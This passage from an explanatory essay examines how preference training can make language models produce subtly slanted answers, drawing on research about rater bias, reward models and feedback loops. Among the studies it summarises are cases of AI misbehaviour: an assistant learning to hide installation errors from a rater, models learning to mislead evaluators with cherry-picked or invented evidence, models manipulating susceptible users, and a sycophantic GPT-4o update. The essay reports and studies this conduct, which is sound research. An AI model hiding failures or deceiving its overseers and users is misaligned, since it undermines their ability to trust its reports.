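Some do. Suppose raters would choose a slanted answer 40% of the time if they never slipped, and that random slips reverse a share ε of their votes. The recorded win rate p′ is then related to the true rate p by

p′ − 0.5 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 0.5)

When 20% of votes are reversed (ε = 20%), the slanted answer's recorded win rate is 44%, so the reward gap has the right sign but is too small. A developer who knows ε can correct for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of DPO that subtracts the expected effect of the reversed votes, and puts typical error rates at 5–20%. At ε = 50%, the votes are random and no correction can help.

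Reward models still work fairly well when some of their training labels are random. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.80 on a standard benchmark, close to its score with clean data. With entirely random labels, it scored 0.53, where guessing would give 0.5.

Averaging out random error still takes a lot of data, because pressure magnifies any error that remains. In case (a), raters are indifferent, but with only 400 mixed pairs, chance could easily produce a split of 52.5% to 47.5%. If the reward model fitted that split exactly, training at β = 10 would raise the slanted share from 30% to 54%. If the split were reversed, the share would fall to 14%.

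Systematic error is different, because the reward model learns it more reliably as data increases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* gives a hypothetical example in which a fifth of votes come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. This raises the overall win rate of such answers from 50% to 53% and their score by 0.12. If these were the slanted answers in case (a), their share would rise from 30% to 44% at β = 5. With 100 comparisons, chance variation would easily hide a three-point lean. With 10,000, the lean would be six times the typical size of chance variation, and the reward model could learn it reliably.

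The same paper gives an example in which 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the lean harder to measure but does not reduce it.

The votes also can't show that a shared lean is an error. If slanted and balanced answers are equally good but every rater has a 0.4-point bias towards the slanted ones, the votes on every pair will be the same as if the slanted answers really were 0.4 points better and the raters were fair. Ferrara and colleagues prove that no number of votes can resolve this ambiguity. If enough raters judge the same pairs, the votes do show how much each rater's lean differs from the others', so a developer could spot an unusually partisan rater, but not a lean that the whole panel shares.

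A correct minority is also easy to mistake for noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, are noisy, and says that this noise tends to concentrate on complex or ambiguous prompts. In case (c), when 10% of raters notice the slant, most of their votes go against the majority. A filter that treated dissent as error would discard the only votes that contain information about the slant.

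### Penalising slant directly

Since training amplifies the reward gap, a developer could try to cancel it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common:

λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the same averages of e^(βr) as before, m₁ for answers that agree and m₀ for answers that don't. For slant in case (b), the formula gives λ = 0.405, which equals the slanted answers' lead. The slanted share then stays at 30% rather than falling to zero, because the penalty is only meant to prevent an increase.

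Shapira and colleagues didn't test this exact penalty in training, though they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The penalty needs a detector that recognises the trait. They point out that selective framing often conveys a stance, which makes soft endorsement hard to tell from neutrality, and that training can exploit a detector's mistakes.

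Suppose that in case (b) the detector catches half of the slanted answers and gives each of those the correct penalty. At β = 5, 65% of answers are slanted after training, compared with 76% without any penalty. Nearly nine-tenths of the remaining slanted answers are of the kind the detector misses, because those kept their full lead, so the penalty mostly changes which slanted answers the model writes.

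Ferrara and colleagues remove a shared bias by instead fitting a separate number for how much raters favour a trait, so that this preference doesn't have to enter the model. This undid 81–95% of the shift on the signatures. But their method also requires someone to name the trait in advance, and it needs a program that can detect it in the text. A program can easily detect a first name or measure an answer's length, but to detect that an argument about rent control is missing, it would have to be given that argument.

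### Raters who see only part of what matters

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who reason sensibly but can't see everything relevant to their judgement. These raters form a belief about what they can't see and choose whatever seems best given that belief. Training then maximises how good the AI's behaviour looks to them, which may differ from how good it is.

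Lang and colleagues' main example is an AI assistant that installs software while the rater reads a log. If an installation fails, an error message appears, but the assistant can run a command that hides it. When the log contains no message, the rater has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, training teaches the assistant to hide its errors. They call this deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates how well the assistant did.

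Suspicious raters cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, and a rater who sees no trace assumes the assistant skipped it. The assistant learns to print a long, detailed log to prove it did the work, even though the rater would rather not read one. This is called overjustification, which means accepting a worse result to make a good impression.

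Lang and colleagues prove that one or both of these must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best to the rater isn't truly the best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The same problems arise with DPO. Even unlimited comparisons and a perfect understanding of the rater's beliefs may not be enough to work out what the rater would want if they could see everything.

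The paper is about agents and logs, but its model fits one-sided answers fairly well. A rater who reads the whole slanted rent-control answer still can't see the arguments that the language model could have included. If raters trust that nothing important is missing, they won't penalize an omission, much as they wouldn't penalize a hidden error. If they are suspicious, the language model may instead learn to make its answers look balanced with long lists of caveats and repeated reminders that the issue is complex, which don't make up for the missing argument about tenants.

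So making raters more suspicious could just replace one fault with another. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the model about anything relevant to the rating. To detect slant, a rater might ask for the strongest argument that the answer leaves out. They note that getting reliable answers to such questions is an unsolved problem.

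## Have reward models and trained models been found to favour slanted answers?

Researchers have found political leanings in reward models, and have found that training on people's approval can make a model more misleading, populist or flattering. But nobody seems to have tested the question directly by scoring slanted and balanced answers with a reward model, training a language model on those scores, and counting the slanted answers before and after. The existing studies measured things that resemble subtle slant, such as openly stated opinions, values expressed in one word, bad arguments for wrong answers, and campaign rhetoric.

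### Political opinions in reward models

A reward model scores text, so researchers can test it for slant by comparing its scores for opposing opinions. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three public reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was widest in the largest model, though the three also differed in their training data and methods.

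To test whether those models leaned left because their raters did, Fulay and colleagues trained 12 more reward models without human preferences. They trained these only to score true statements above false ones, using facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to draw out false answers, and very obvious facts written by language models. They removed the little political content they found in this data. Eleven of the 12 models still scored left-leaning statements higher on average.

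Phrasing shared by true statements and left-leaning ones explains at most part of the lean. Fulay and colleagues tested this explanation by training a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. Its results resembled those of the real reward models on the obvious facts but not on the other three datasets. The researchers did not settle what causes the lean.

The lean also varied by topic. On tax, both kinds of reward model scored right-leaning statements higher than left-leaning ones, and those trained on truthfulness did the same on the death penalty.

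These results concern declared opinions, which raters can easily see. They also compare left with right, while the reward gap that matters for slant is between slanted and balanced answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's answers are equally likely to be slanted left, slanted right or balanced, and that a reward model scores them 0, −0.3 and +0.5. Although the reward model favours left over right, training at β = 5 would leave 91% of answers balanced, 7% slanted left and 2% slanted right. So a reward model with a political preference could still reduce slant overall if it scored balanced answers above both. Fulay and colleagues didn't test balanced statements. GPT-3.5 also wrote the statements for both sides, and it may have written better ones for the left.

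A later study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), appears to contradict the finding of a left lean. Elle had seven public reward models score every possible reply to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle then converted the scores into percentages, as if each model were a population answering the survey, and compared them with the real answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed a lot in how closely they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were broadly the same. These were people from the American South with less formal education, who are not an obviously left-leaning group. The worst matches included people with more extreme political ideologies.

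Differences between the reward models can't be the whole explanation, because UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa appear in both studies. The way Elle measured a match probably matters more. For a question with two options, the match is 1 minus the difference between the reward model's percentage and the group's. Suppose a reward model's scores amount to 60% for the left-leaning option:

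| Invented group | Share choosing the left-leaning option | Match with the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong liberals | 90% | 0.70 |
| A divided group | 50% | 0.90 |
| Strong conservatives | 10% | 0.50 |

The divided group matches the reward model best even though the model leans left. This would fit Elle's finding that people with extreme ideologies match poorly, although it doesn't prove that less educated Southerners matched well because they were divided. Both studies can be right, and neither shows how a reward model would score the two rent-control answers.

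Elle also added text to the prompt to steer the reward models towards a chosen group's views, but found that this wasn't enough to overcome their biases. A developer therefore can't count on such prompts alone to fix a lean in the reward model.

### What a reward model inherits

Developers normally build a reward model by taking a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text and retraining it to score answers. If the raters' choices don't settle some question, the reward model may fall back on what it learned from that text.

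Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading reward models score every possible one-word reply in their vocabularies to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some of the reward models were built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. In earlier work, a Llama-based reward model had given its top scores to versions of "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to versions of "Love", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

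Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models, including versions that had only been pre-trained.

They then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings, to see whether learning from raters' choices would remove the difference. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed at first, stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, and never closed. With a different dataset, the two models became close after roughly 100,000 comparisons, but a reward model built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both at that point. Another team's pair of reward models differed strikingly even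 after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

A preference for "freedom" over "love" isn't a political slant, and one-word replies are too short to slant by omission. But the result undermines an assumption in the mathematics of preference training, that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly. If the raters were indifferent to slant but the reward model had inherited a lean that added 0.2 points to the score of slanted replies, training at β = 5 would raise the share of slanted replies from 30% to 54%.

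Enough mixed pairs would correct this, because evenly split votes pull the two scores together. But political argument is a small part of raters' work, and a developer has no reason to collect more comparisons to correct a slant that nobody has noticed.

### Preferences that the raters don't share

Reward models can also learn from preference data to favour features that the raters would reject if they saw them in isolation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote 100 answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in that feature, and three people judged each pair.

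The researchers then calculated how strongly each feature correlated with an answer being chosen, from −1 (the answer with more of the feature always loses) to +1 (that answer always wins). The average was −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked these features, and +0.36 for a strong reward model. On jargon and vagueness, reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice on more than half of the answer pairs.

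The training data may help explain the reward models' preference for jargon. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the original raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, though they may have been choosing expertise that happened to come with jargon. This slight tendency in the votes accompanied a much stronger preference in the reward models. However, reward models favoured sycophantic answers about as often as people did.

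None of the five features is slant, but the result suggests that reward models may not favour balance. A reward model that scores vague answers highly may do the same for one that calls rent control a complex issue with many perspectives and then says almost nothing about tenants.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also tested a remedy that could work for slant. The researchers took answers that raters had rejected, added one of the unwanted features, and trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the altered answer was marked as the worse one. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness. For slant, a developer could have a language model write slanted versions of rejected answers. Raters would not have to notice the slant, because the developer would already know which answer had it.

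But disagreement about sycophancy rose slightly, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already favoured sycophancy a little less than people did, and the extra training overcorrected. Overcorrecting for slant would be worse, because the reward model might give an answer a lower score for following the evidence when the evidence supports one side.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

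The reward model results don't show what happens to the language model after training. The best evidence that ordinary preference training can exploit people's blind spots comes from questions with right and wrong answers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For each question, the first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage and earned more for correct decisions. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each program.

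After training, evaluators approved the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly any more accurate. The evaluators also got worse at spotting errors:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
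| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Lack of effort doesn't explain this, because the reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, it improved and its answers misled people far less often. So the flawed reward caused the problem, without anyone telling the models to deceive people.

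Some of the trained model's methods closely resemble slant. It quoted passages that supported a wrong answer and ignored the rest, which misled even evaluators who checked the quotations. It also argued more consistently than the untrained model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Consistency is usually desirable, but it also makes a one-sided argument harder to recognise.

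This failing is related to subtle slant but differs from it, because the reading questions had correct answers and the model was told to argue for one answer. The model also made up evidence, which a subtly slanted answer doesn't do. The evaluators saw one argument at a time, so they lacked the help that a balanced answer gives a rater. They could, however, check every claim against the passage, whereas a rater looking at the slanted rent-control answer has no passage that contains the missing argument.

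Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and it did little better than guessing on programs that had become misleading through ordinary training. In earlier work, a similar detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Most slant experiments use slant that researchers requested, so a detector that works in those experiments may miss slant that training produces by accident.

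### Training to win votes, sales and arguments

In *Moloch's Bargain*, which comes closer to politics, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 simulated people, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

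The trained models won more votes and more sales, but in nine of ten cases a harmful behaviour also became more common. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which became less common. The headline figures are relative increases, which can make the changes seem larger than they are. For example, under the simpler of two training methods, populist rhetoric in Qwen's campaign statements rose by 12.5%, from 26.7% to 30.0% of statements. Disinformation in them rose from 5.7% to 7.0%.

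The small rise in populism is consistent with a slight preference for populist statements and the mild pressure El and Zou applied by choosing between only two messages at a time. If training made the model copy the winners exactly, and populist statements had won every comparison with non-populist ones, their share would have risen from 27% to 46% in one round. Under the same assumption about copying, the actual rise implies that they won about 58% of those comparisons.

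The change in framing is easy to see in the study's examples. Before training, a campaign statement called one candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After training, it described the candidate as standing up to the "radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution. This slant isn't subtle, and a campaign statement is supposed to take a side. Another example, a sales pitch for a watch case, shows how emphasis can become falsehood. The original pitch didn't mention the case's material. One trained version mentioned "high-quality materials", which is vague and flattering, and another said the case was silicone, which wasn't in the product description.

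Using a language model to simulate the voters is a significant weakness, since real voters might have punished the harsher statements. El and Zou tested sales pitches from one of their trained models on real people, who preferred them 56.2% of the time, but didn't repeat this test with campaign statements.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was a much larger study, with real people. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to 19 language models instructed to persuade them on a political issue. The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a reward model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that the reward model rated most persuasive.

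With publicly available Llama models, this selection moved opinions by an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. Leading commercial models showed a smaller gain in persuasion, about 0.6 points, possibly because their replies were too similar for selection by the reward model to make much difference.

A model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how many checkable claims it made in the conversation. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of this rather than a cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate.

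The most persuasive models piled up facts for one side, and most of the facts were true, which is a problem for anyone who relies on fact-checking to catch slant. But these models were told to persuade, and they were rewarded for changing opinions, not for matching raters' preferences. The experiment therefore shows that deliberately selecting for persuasion can produce more persuasive one-sided replies, but not that preference training does this by accident.

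A comparison of two versions of GPT-4o comes closer to showing that. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and 12.5 percentage points fewer of its claims were accurate. The two versions were thought to be the same size, so OpenAI's later training probably caused these differences. Outsiders can't see what that training involved, so they don't know whether raters contributed.

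### An update that users liked

The clearest case from a deployed product also involves GPT-4o and concerns sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company began withdrawing it three days after finishing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

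OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believes that this reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update on the strength of the other results.

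This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the update included several changes at once, so the thumbs ratings may not have been the main cause. Slant could still escape notice in the same way. Training strengthens a trait when high-scoring answers tend to have more of it, and both the training signal and the pre-release test for this update depended partly on whether users liked the result. Testing a slanted model on people who don't notice slant would not reveal the problem. Sycophancy was also easier to catch, because users could see that the chatbot was gushing, and OpenAI spotted the problem within days, whereas users might never complain about a missing argument about tenants.

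Preference training can spread a trait that raters don't favour. In a deliberate demonstration, Hahm and colleagues showed that a bias raters did not favour grew because it came with better answers.

### Where does a model's lean come from?

If a model leans to one side, its raters may not be the cause. The lean could come from its pre-training text, the company's rules, or the evidence itself. The remedy depends on the source. Raters can't remove a slant that came from pre-training if they don't notice it, but better raters may not help much if the slant comes from the company's rules.

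There is some direct evidence that pre-training is a source of the slant. Christian and colleagues traced differences between reward models to the language models they were built on. In Fulay and colleagues' study, the later training of the truthfulness-trained reward models included almost nothing political, so the models had probably picked up their political associations beforehand.

But pre-training can't explain all of the slant. Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models moved left politically during training that followed pre-training. In the Washington Post's test of chatbots, GPT-5.5 was one-sided far more often than Gemini. Their developers presumably pre-train on a lot of the same public text, so much of the difference probably arises later.

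Both could be true. If careful, polite writing on the internet tends to express left-leaning views, preference training that rewards care and politeness would also bring out those views, even if no rater cared about politics. The effect would arise in the same way as in the example of the clearer but slanted answer, with politeness in place of clarity. None of these studies tested this explanation.

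Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, attributes models' left lean to the goals of later training, which are to make them harmless and honest. Hagendorff argues that in practice this means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and misinformation, which are typically progressive concerns, while guidelines don't mention values such as loyalty, authority or tradition. Honesty adds to the lean when the right is more likely to reject the scientific consensus, as with climate change. On this view, training the lean away would be a mistake.

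The argument is plausible for some topics, since saying that vaccines work shouldn't count as slant. But it explains much less about policy disputes. Most economists reject the claimed benefits of rent control, so honesty about the research would pull a model to the right on that question. The reward models trained on truthfulness don't fit the argument well either. They leaned left about three and a half times as strongly on labour unions as on climate change, although there is much less scientific consensus on the merits of unions, and they leaned right on tax. Calling the lean "inevitable" is also too strong, because Gemini mostly avoids it.

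Written rules affect training directly. OpenAI says its rewards depend partly on fit with its Model Spec, along with correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Under the Spec, models should be objective by default, so following it should reduce slant. Rules against harm could still produce a lean if a model treats one side's arguments as more dangerous to repeat. But a company's stated aims don't reliably predict the result. As Hagendorff notes, xAI set out to make Grok an "anti-woke" alternative to other models, yet Grok leaned left in the Post's test.

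Pre-training probably supplies many of a model's leanings, and later training strongly affects how much they show. The evidence that raters' blind spots add to political lean is weaker, because it comes from the mathematics of preference training and from studies of other failings, such as flattery and convincing but wrong answers.

A developer could separate these causes by training several copies of one pre-trained model. Some copies would learn from mostly left-leaning raters, some from mostly right-leaning raters and some from a mixed panel. Half of each group would also train on the company's written rules. The developer would measure one-sided answers in every copy and in the original. If the copies leaned the same way regardless of who rated them, the raters' politics would be an unlikely cause, though a blind spot shared by all the raters could still be one.

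## Can slant become entrenched over repeated rounds?

The calculations so far cover a single round of training, with raters whose views stay fixed. But developers keep releasing new models, and raters use chatbots too. If a slanted model changes what its users think, and some of those users judge the next model's answers, the slant could grow from one model to the next. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) asserts that this already happens, and that biases "compound across generations". The evidence is much patchier than that:

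| Step in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A model gives slanted answers | Shown |
| People who use it move towards its slant | Shown in experiments, but the effect is tiny in the one long test of ordinary use |
| Some of them rate answers, and now choose slanted ones more often | Assumed |
| Training on their choices makes the next model more slanted | Follows from the mathematics, and shown with simulated raters |
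| The slant keeps growing over many rounds | Shown only in simulations and small training experiments, under some settings |

### Learning a bias from a machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on the second step. The researchers first showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

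Another 50 people then did the task alongside the classifier. They gave their own answer, saw the classifier's and could change their mind. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the classifier and 61.4% of the time in the last of six blocks with it. These were the answers people gave before seeing the classifier's answer for that set of faces, so they weren't just copying it. A group that saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's did not drift this way. When the researchers passed the classifier off as a person, people drifted less, ending at 55.3%.

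The classifier's fivefold exaggeration depended on how noisy its training data were. When the labels were accurate except for 3% that the researchers had switched towards "sad", its bias was only 3 percentage points. When the labels were random with the same small lean, it answered "more sad" every time, because always guessing the more common answer was the best it could do. Votes on subtle slant may be closer to the second case, with a small lean and little other signal to learn from.

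In the next experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving right. They worked with three algorithms for 30 trials each: an accurate one, a noisy one and one whose estimates were about 25 points too high on average. The accurate algorithm cut people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates went from 0.6 points too high to 2.7. When 50 others used only the biased algorithm for five blocks, the bias it induced averaged 5 points and grew over time.

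Glickman and Sharot's participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was equal. A rater in the same position would have no reason to correct for a slant they had absorbed.

The third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced pictures of White men 85% of the time when asked for a financial manager. After briefly seeing these pictures, people picked a White man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. The choices of people who saw abstract patterns instead didn't change significantly.

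These experiments are not about politics, and they cover only one round of the loop. Nobody trained a second classifier on the answers of people the first had biased. Glickman and Sharot also say it is unknown how long the bias lasts.

From their numbers, whether a lean grows seems to depend on how much training multiplies it and how much of the result people absorb. In the face task, training multiplied the lean by about five, and people then absorbed roughly three-quarters of the classifier's lean. If both held in every round, the lean would initially grow almost fourfold each time. But in the longer dots experiment, people absorbed only about a fifth of the biased algorithm's lean. If they absorbed a tenth, a fivefold multiplication would leave half the lean after each round, and it would die out unless something else kept adding to it.

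### How far do ordinary users move?

Political views may move much less. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation, and it continued to do so for eight weeks.

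It moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over time, which counts against any theory in which small nudges accumulate.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never encountered it. But even among people the arguments did reach, the estimated effect was only 0.068. People also noticed something, since they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

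This is the best evidence against the loop, but it concerns asides in conversations about other things, whereas someone who asks about rent control gets a whole answer on it. A smaller test on the same platform comes closer to that situation. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a balanced account or a more positive one. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The biased autocomplete experiment also found shifts among people writing about the topic in question.

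Raters read answers closely because it is their job, so the social media test may apply to them better than the eight-week test. But they read about many topics, and a rater might see only a handful of answers on rent control in a year.

### Do their votes move too?

A rater could change their mind about rent control and still recognise a one-sided answer. The feedback loop occurs only if using a slanted model changes which answers raters prefer, and no published study seems to have measured that change after weeks of use.

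The nearest evidence comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), in which 410 crowdworkers labelled texts on subjective questions, some with a language model's suggestions in view. Seeing the suggestions shifted workers' labels strongly towards the model's and made the workers more confident. Language models then scored much better when graded against these assisted labels than against labels from unassisted workers. A developer who let a slanted model help its raters could therefore find very high agreement between the model and the raters. But the workers could see the suggestions as they chose, so the study doesn't show a lasting change in their judgement.

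Training on live feedback would make the loop more direct, because the model would learn from the same people it influences. OpenAI already uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) goes further and trains a model on whatever the user writes next. A method like this could treat the compliment from Fisher's participant, who had just been talked out of supporting multifamily zoning, as a sign that the slanted answer was good.

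*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly improving a chatbot in public use, concludes that models of user feedback are unsuitable for training the chatbot directly. For example, users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers used these models only as an extra score for choosing between candidate answers.

Averages can also hide harm to a small group of users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

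### What repetition adds

Slant can grow over repeated rounds even if raters' preferences stay the same. In the earlier example, the model slants 30% of its answers, and slanted answers win 60% of mixed pairs because they read as clearer. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of slant by 1.5. The next round multiplies the odds by 1.5 again if it starts from the trained model and measures the penalty for drifting from there. Five rounds at β = 1 then have the same effect as one round at β = 5. If each round instead restarts from the original model, the odds stay at 1.5 times their original value.

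Now suppose that raters also drift. For every 10 percentage points by which the previous model's slanted share exceeded 30%, they choose slanted answers one point more often. This rate is invented. The slanted share after each round would be:

| Round | Restart, raters fixed | Restart, raters drift | Continue, raters fixed | Continue, raters drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
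| 2 | 39% | 40% | 49% | 50% |
| 3 | 39% | 40% | 59% | 62% |
| 5 | 39% | 40% | 76% | 84% |

Here the choice of starting point matters far more than the raters' drift, but restarting doesn't fully stop slant from growing. At β = 5, the same drift would eventually raise the slanted share from 76% to about 93% even with restarts.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment with real models. They gave small models an odd trait, such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated rounds of DPO that always treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's. The trait could reliably grow, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the last, but it mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original model.

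Roe and colleagues assumed the preference for the latest model and didn't test political slant. They see some protection against entrenchment because models with a growing trait often became repetitive or incoherent, which people would notice. I expect less protection against slant by omission, because an answer can leave out the best counterargument to its position and still read well.

Velez and colleagues' data provide some evidence that selection would favour covert persuasion over open persuasion. They had a public reward model score covertly and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, and the covert ones scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. They didn't report a comparison with neutral replies, which would matter most here.

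### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this kind of loop can lock a whole population into a false belief. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown number by repeatedly making noisy observations and consulting an AI, which forms its own belief from theirs. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer is partly based on what they told it earlier. They therefore count their own evidence twice, the AI learns from their updated beliefs, and they count the same evidence again.

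Let N be the number of people plus the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

Everyone converges on the right answer below that threshold, because new observations outweigh early errors. Above it, the loop counts early errors so often that later observations can't correct them. With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 in each direction are enough to cross the threshold. Nobody has to start out biased, so the loop could entrench an accidental slant as easily as a deliberate one.

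Qiu and colleagues note that people give each person's views less weight as the group grows, so the threshold may not be as low as it looks for a chatbot with millions of users. In their model, people also never talk to one another or realize that the AI is repeating their own views back to them.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played people with opinions on four contentious topics taken from Reddit. Another copy played a trusted authority that read all their opinions and broadcast a summary. Over 200 rounds, opinions clustered near one extreme or the other. The models were instructed how far to trust the authority, so the result may reflect how such models respond to a summary more than how people would.

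For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a year-long record of people using ChatGPT through another website. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of GPT. Over the longer term, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Among the heaviest users, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

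Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different uses. Users could also raise fewer topics without changing their opinions. The data don't show whether the answers users received were slanted.

### AI-written text in the training data

Slant could also return without any rater, through AI-written text in pre-training data. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an estimate by the firm Graphite that AI has written about half of new online articles since early 2025. Graphite drew its sample from Common Crawl, a web archive that developers often use for training. ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing* reports that Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing in 10% of pages collected in July 2026, and in 35% of those published since ChatGPT's launch. The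 35% covers only pages with a detectable date, which Pew says aren't a random sample of the web.

Training on a lot of AI text doesn't necessarily make slant grow. Roe and colleagues also trained models repeatedly on documents that earlier models had written, and a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials, though their experiments were tiny compared with real pre-training. A more common worry is that this kind of training reduces variety. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) found that it did, and that fresh data slowed the decline without stopping it. But *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which compared 27 language models on 155 topics, found that the variety of claims in their answers had risen substantially over three years.

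### What could break the loop

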